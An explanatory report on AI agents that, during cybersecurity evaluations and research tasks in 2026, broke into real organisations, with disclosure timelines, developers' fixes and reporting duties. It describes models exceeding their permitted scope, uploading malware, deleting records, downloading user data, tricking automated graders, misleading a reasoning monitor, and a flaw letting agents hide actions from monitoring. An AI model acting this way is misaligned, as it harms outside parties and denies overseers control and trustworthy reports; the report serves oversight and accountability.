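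On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

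## When developers detected and reported other breaches in 2026

The disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led to the discovery of most of the other cases. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic began searching its test records and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It told Irregular, the security company that had built the test environments, and Irregular alerted other developers whose models had used them. Some of these breaches were months old, and no developer has said that it noticed one before July. OpenAI found another breach, of an Australian government website, when it reviewed its records in August.

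In the table, the brackets under "Developer knew" show the time since the event, and those in the next two columns show the time since the date the developer knew.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Made public | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (7–9 days) | 20 July (same day) | 21 July (1 day), after Hugging Face's own announcement on 16 July | Hugging Face |
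| Anthropic: three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July (12–16 weeks for the earliest) | 27 July (3 days); one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July (6 days) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August or September (6–8 months) | Unknown | September (delay unknown) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: test run by Irregular | Unknown | 29 July (delay unknown) | Unknown | 4 August (6 days) | Irregular told OpenAI |
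| Meta: one outside service | Unknown | Late July (delay unknown) | Unknown | 5 August (about a week) | Irregular told Meta |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July at the latest (up to 13 weeks) | Unknown | 18 September (at least 7 weeks) | Unclear; Irregular told Google |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | 12 August at the latest (54 days) | 10 September (29 days) | 24 September, by the government (43 days) | OpenAI |

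Most of the delay came before the developer knew about the breach. Four of the seven cases became public within about a week of the developer finding out. Meta's delay might have been longer without press coverage, because the company confirmed its breach on the day The Information reported it. In four cases, we don't know when the affected party found out, which matters a great deal if a company's passwords are in someone else's test records.

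### Anthropic's search and what it missed

In each of Anthropic's cases, a model that was supposed to attack a fictional target in a closed simulation attacked real organisations, because the environment had an internet connection it should not have had. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first three. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of its review and identified the incidents among 141,006 test runs the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

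Anthropic called this a proactive review. No victim had prompted it, but the evidence had been in the company's records since April. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised this delay in a letter to Dario Amodei on 2 September. Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers to his earlier questions suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not said whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents.

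Anthropic later found a fourth breach, which happened in January, and traced it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts so that it could disclose quickly, and the agents missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering records for METR, which led to the discovery of the January breach. Anthropic then extended its search far beyond its cyber evaluations, to about 481 million transcripts, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other case of similar severity.

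Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment because, it said, the models believed they were in a simulation. It later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. In a fuller assessment, it found that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

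The later assessment also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at one company, which the July post does not mention. Early disclosure was still better because it let other developers start looking. But readers should treat a developer's account of the cause as provisional if it was published within a week of the discovery.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), both kinds of evaluation and most of the paused training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review.

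The main new safeguard is a classifier that monitors for a model probing the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. Separate monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because they too treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. A developer that relies on reasoning to detect misconduct therefore needs a separate check on the model's actions.

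Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before each one.
- Let the model try to escape first, under close supervision, to find weaknesses.
- Check that each exercise is solvable, because models tend to look for other ways in when it is not.
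- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end any run that leaves its scope.

The fourth practice addresses a mistake in Anthropic's prompts. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and it had set no limits on where they could search.

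Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of an effort that began in early April, not a response to the breaches, and most teams had met their goals by early summer. Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, for which Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterward.

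Better training has reduced the problem but not removed it, so isolation will remain necessary. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real behaviour.

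METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches. OpenAI gave its reviewers a much narrower remit after the Hugging Face breach.

### Four developers and one testing company

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had exploited a real website during one of its tests. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the case on 4 August. Meta also learned from Irregular that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside service, according to *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz).

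Google first commented publicly on 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular's statement that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

Google said it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini did stop in all three cases, which is better than Claude Opus 4.7 did. However, it stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems, in one case by guessing a password, and the test's isolation had already failed. Anthropic had made the fault public in July, so other developers probably missed little technical warning because of Google's silence, but that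 silence did hide how widespread the problem was.

The companies assigned blame differently. Meta attributed its breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Under such an arrangement, each side could assume that the other had checked the isolation, and quite possibly neither would have done so.

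The response also depended on both companies. Irregular knew who its customers were and could repair the environment for all of them at once. But Anthropic found its breaches in its own transcripts, and repairing the environment would not have revealed which organisations its models had entered. A developer that uses an outside tester should therefore specify in the contract who verifies the isolation, who watches the network traffic, who informs the victims and how quickly the tester must warn its other customers. Casar asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, and complained that Anthropic had not addressed the question.

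Separate responses can also confuse the victims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a breach that occurred because a fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. If all three breaches came from the same exercise, several developers' models may have targeted one business, which may then have received a separate notice from each developer. None of the three has publicly identified the company or website involved.

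### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while searching its records for misaligned behaviour, and that the government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. The delay was actually about 83 days, because the 84-day figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the notice.

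Of those days, 29 passed after the discovery, a delay OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was reasonable, since the review covered billions of runs and a mistaken report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI had found that its agent could run commands on the server without an account or password, and anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it during those weeks. OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, much as it had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

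Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI sent its notice to the wrong place, a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, at 2.42am on 10 September. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

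The flaw stayed open for more than five days after OpenAI's email, and the agency was responsible for part of that delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for reporting the breach late and for using a public mailbox. He also said the investigation would look at why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

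OpenAI was also only partly responsible for the two weeks between the email and Albanese's announcement. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. The same day, ministerial staff were discussing press reports of OpenAI's new targets for publishing incidents: six business days if a case was ready for disclosure, and 12 if it needed a minor investigation. These targets cover publication, so a company could meet them and still be slow to warn the victim.

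### Which of the breaches had to be reported

No company or regulator appears to have said publicly whether any of these breaches was a reportable incident under California's SB 53 or the EU's rules. What they have said is less direct:

- Google notified "authorities", according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, which does not name them or say that the law required it.
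- Anthropic had not told Casar whether it had informed any government body about models acting outside their authorised environments.
- An Australian ministerial briefing described the Medicare breach as "low impact" and without regulatory implications. The government later set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a criminal offence.
- A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

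California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. This is consistent with the view that SB 53's definition did not apply, but does not prove it. A developer may also have filed a confidential report without the public knowing.

The answer therefore has to come from the wording of the laws, which a regulator or court could read differently. In California, the facts seem to rule out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody has reported a death or injury from any of these breaches, which excludes the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control. The known damage is also far below the level of a catastrophe.

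The Hugging Face breach comes closest to the remaining category, deception. If the models' attempts to trick their automated graders counted as deceiving OpenAI and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its models to the breach. The case for Mythos 5 is weaker because, although its reasoning misled a monitor in later tests, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not apply to either company, since these tests measured hacking. California law probably did not require a report of any of the seven cases, and New York's law was not yet in force.

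The EU's Code of Practice, which all four developers except Meta signed, is more likely to apply, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. If the Code covers a model's attack on an outside company, the attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example, and OpenAI's report to the AI Office would have been due on 25 July. Anthropic's reports on its first three cases would have been due on 29 July, the day before it published them. The companies' public statements would not have replaced these reports. It is harder to call the breaches by Google's models serious, which stopped early, or the Medicare breach, which is not known to have exposed any patient records.

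A developer could object that its duties cover only models it offers in the EU, and that many of the models involved were unreleased. This objection would be less persuasive in the Hugging Face case, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Meta, which is bound only by the AI Act itself, would have to report its incident only if it seriously harmed property or breached fundamental rights law, and Meta has published too little to tell whether it did. Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data might also meet this test if the data included personal information about Europeans.

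Irregular probably had no duty to report under either set of rules, because both place that duty on developers and Irregular only tests their models. If an outside tester finds a breach, the developer's reporting period does not start until the tester tells the developer.
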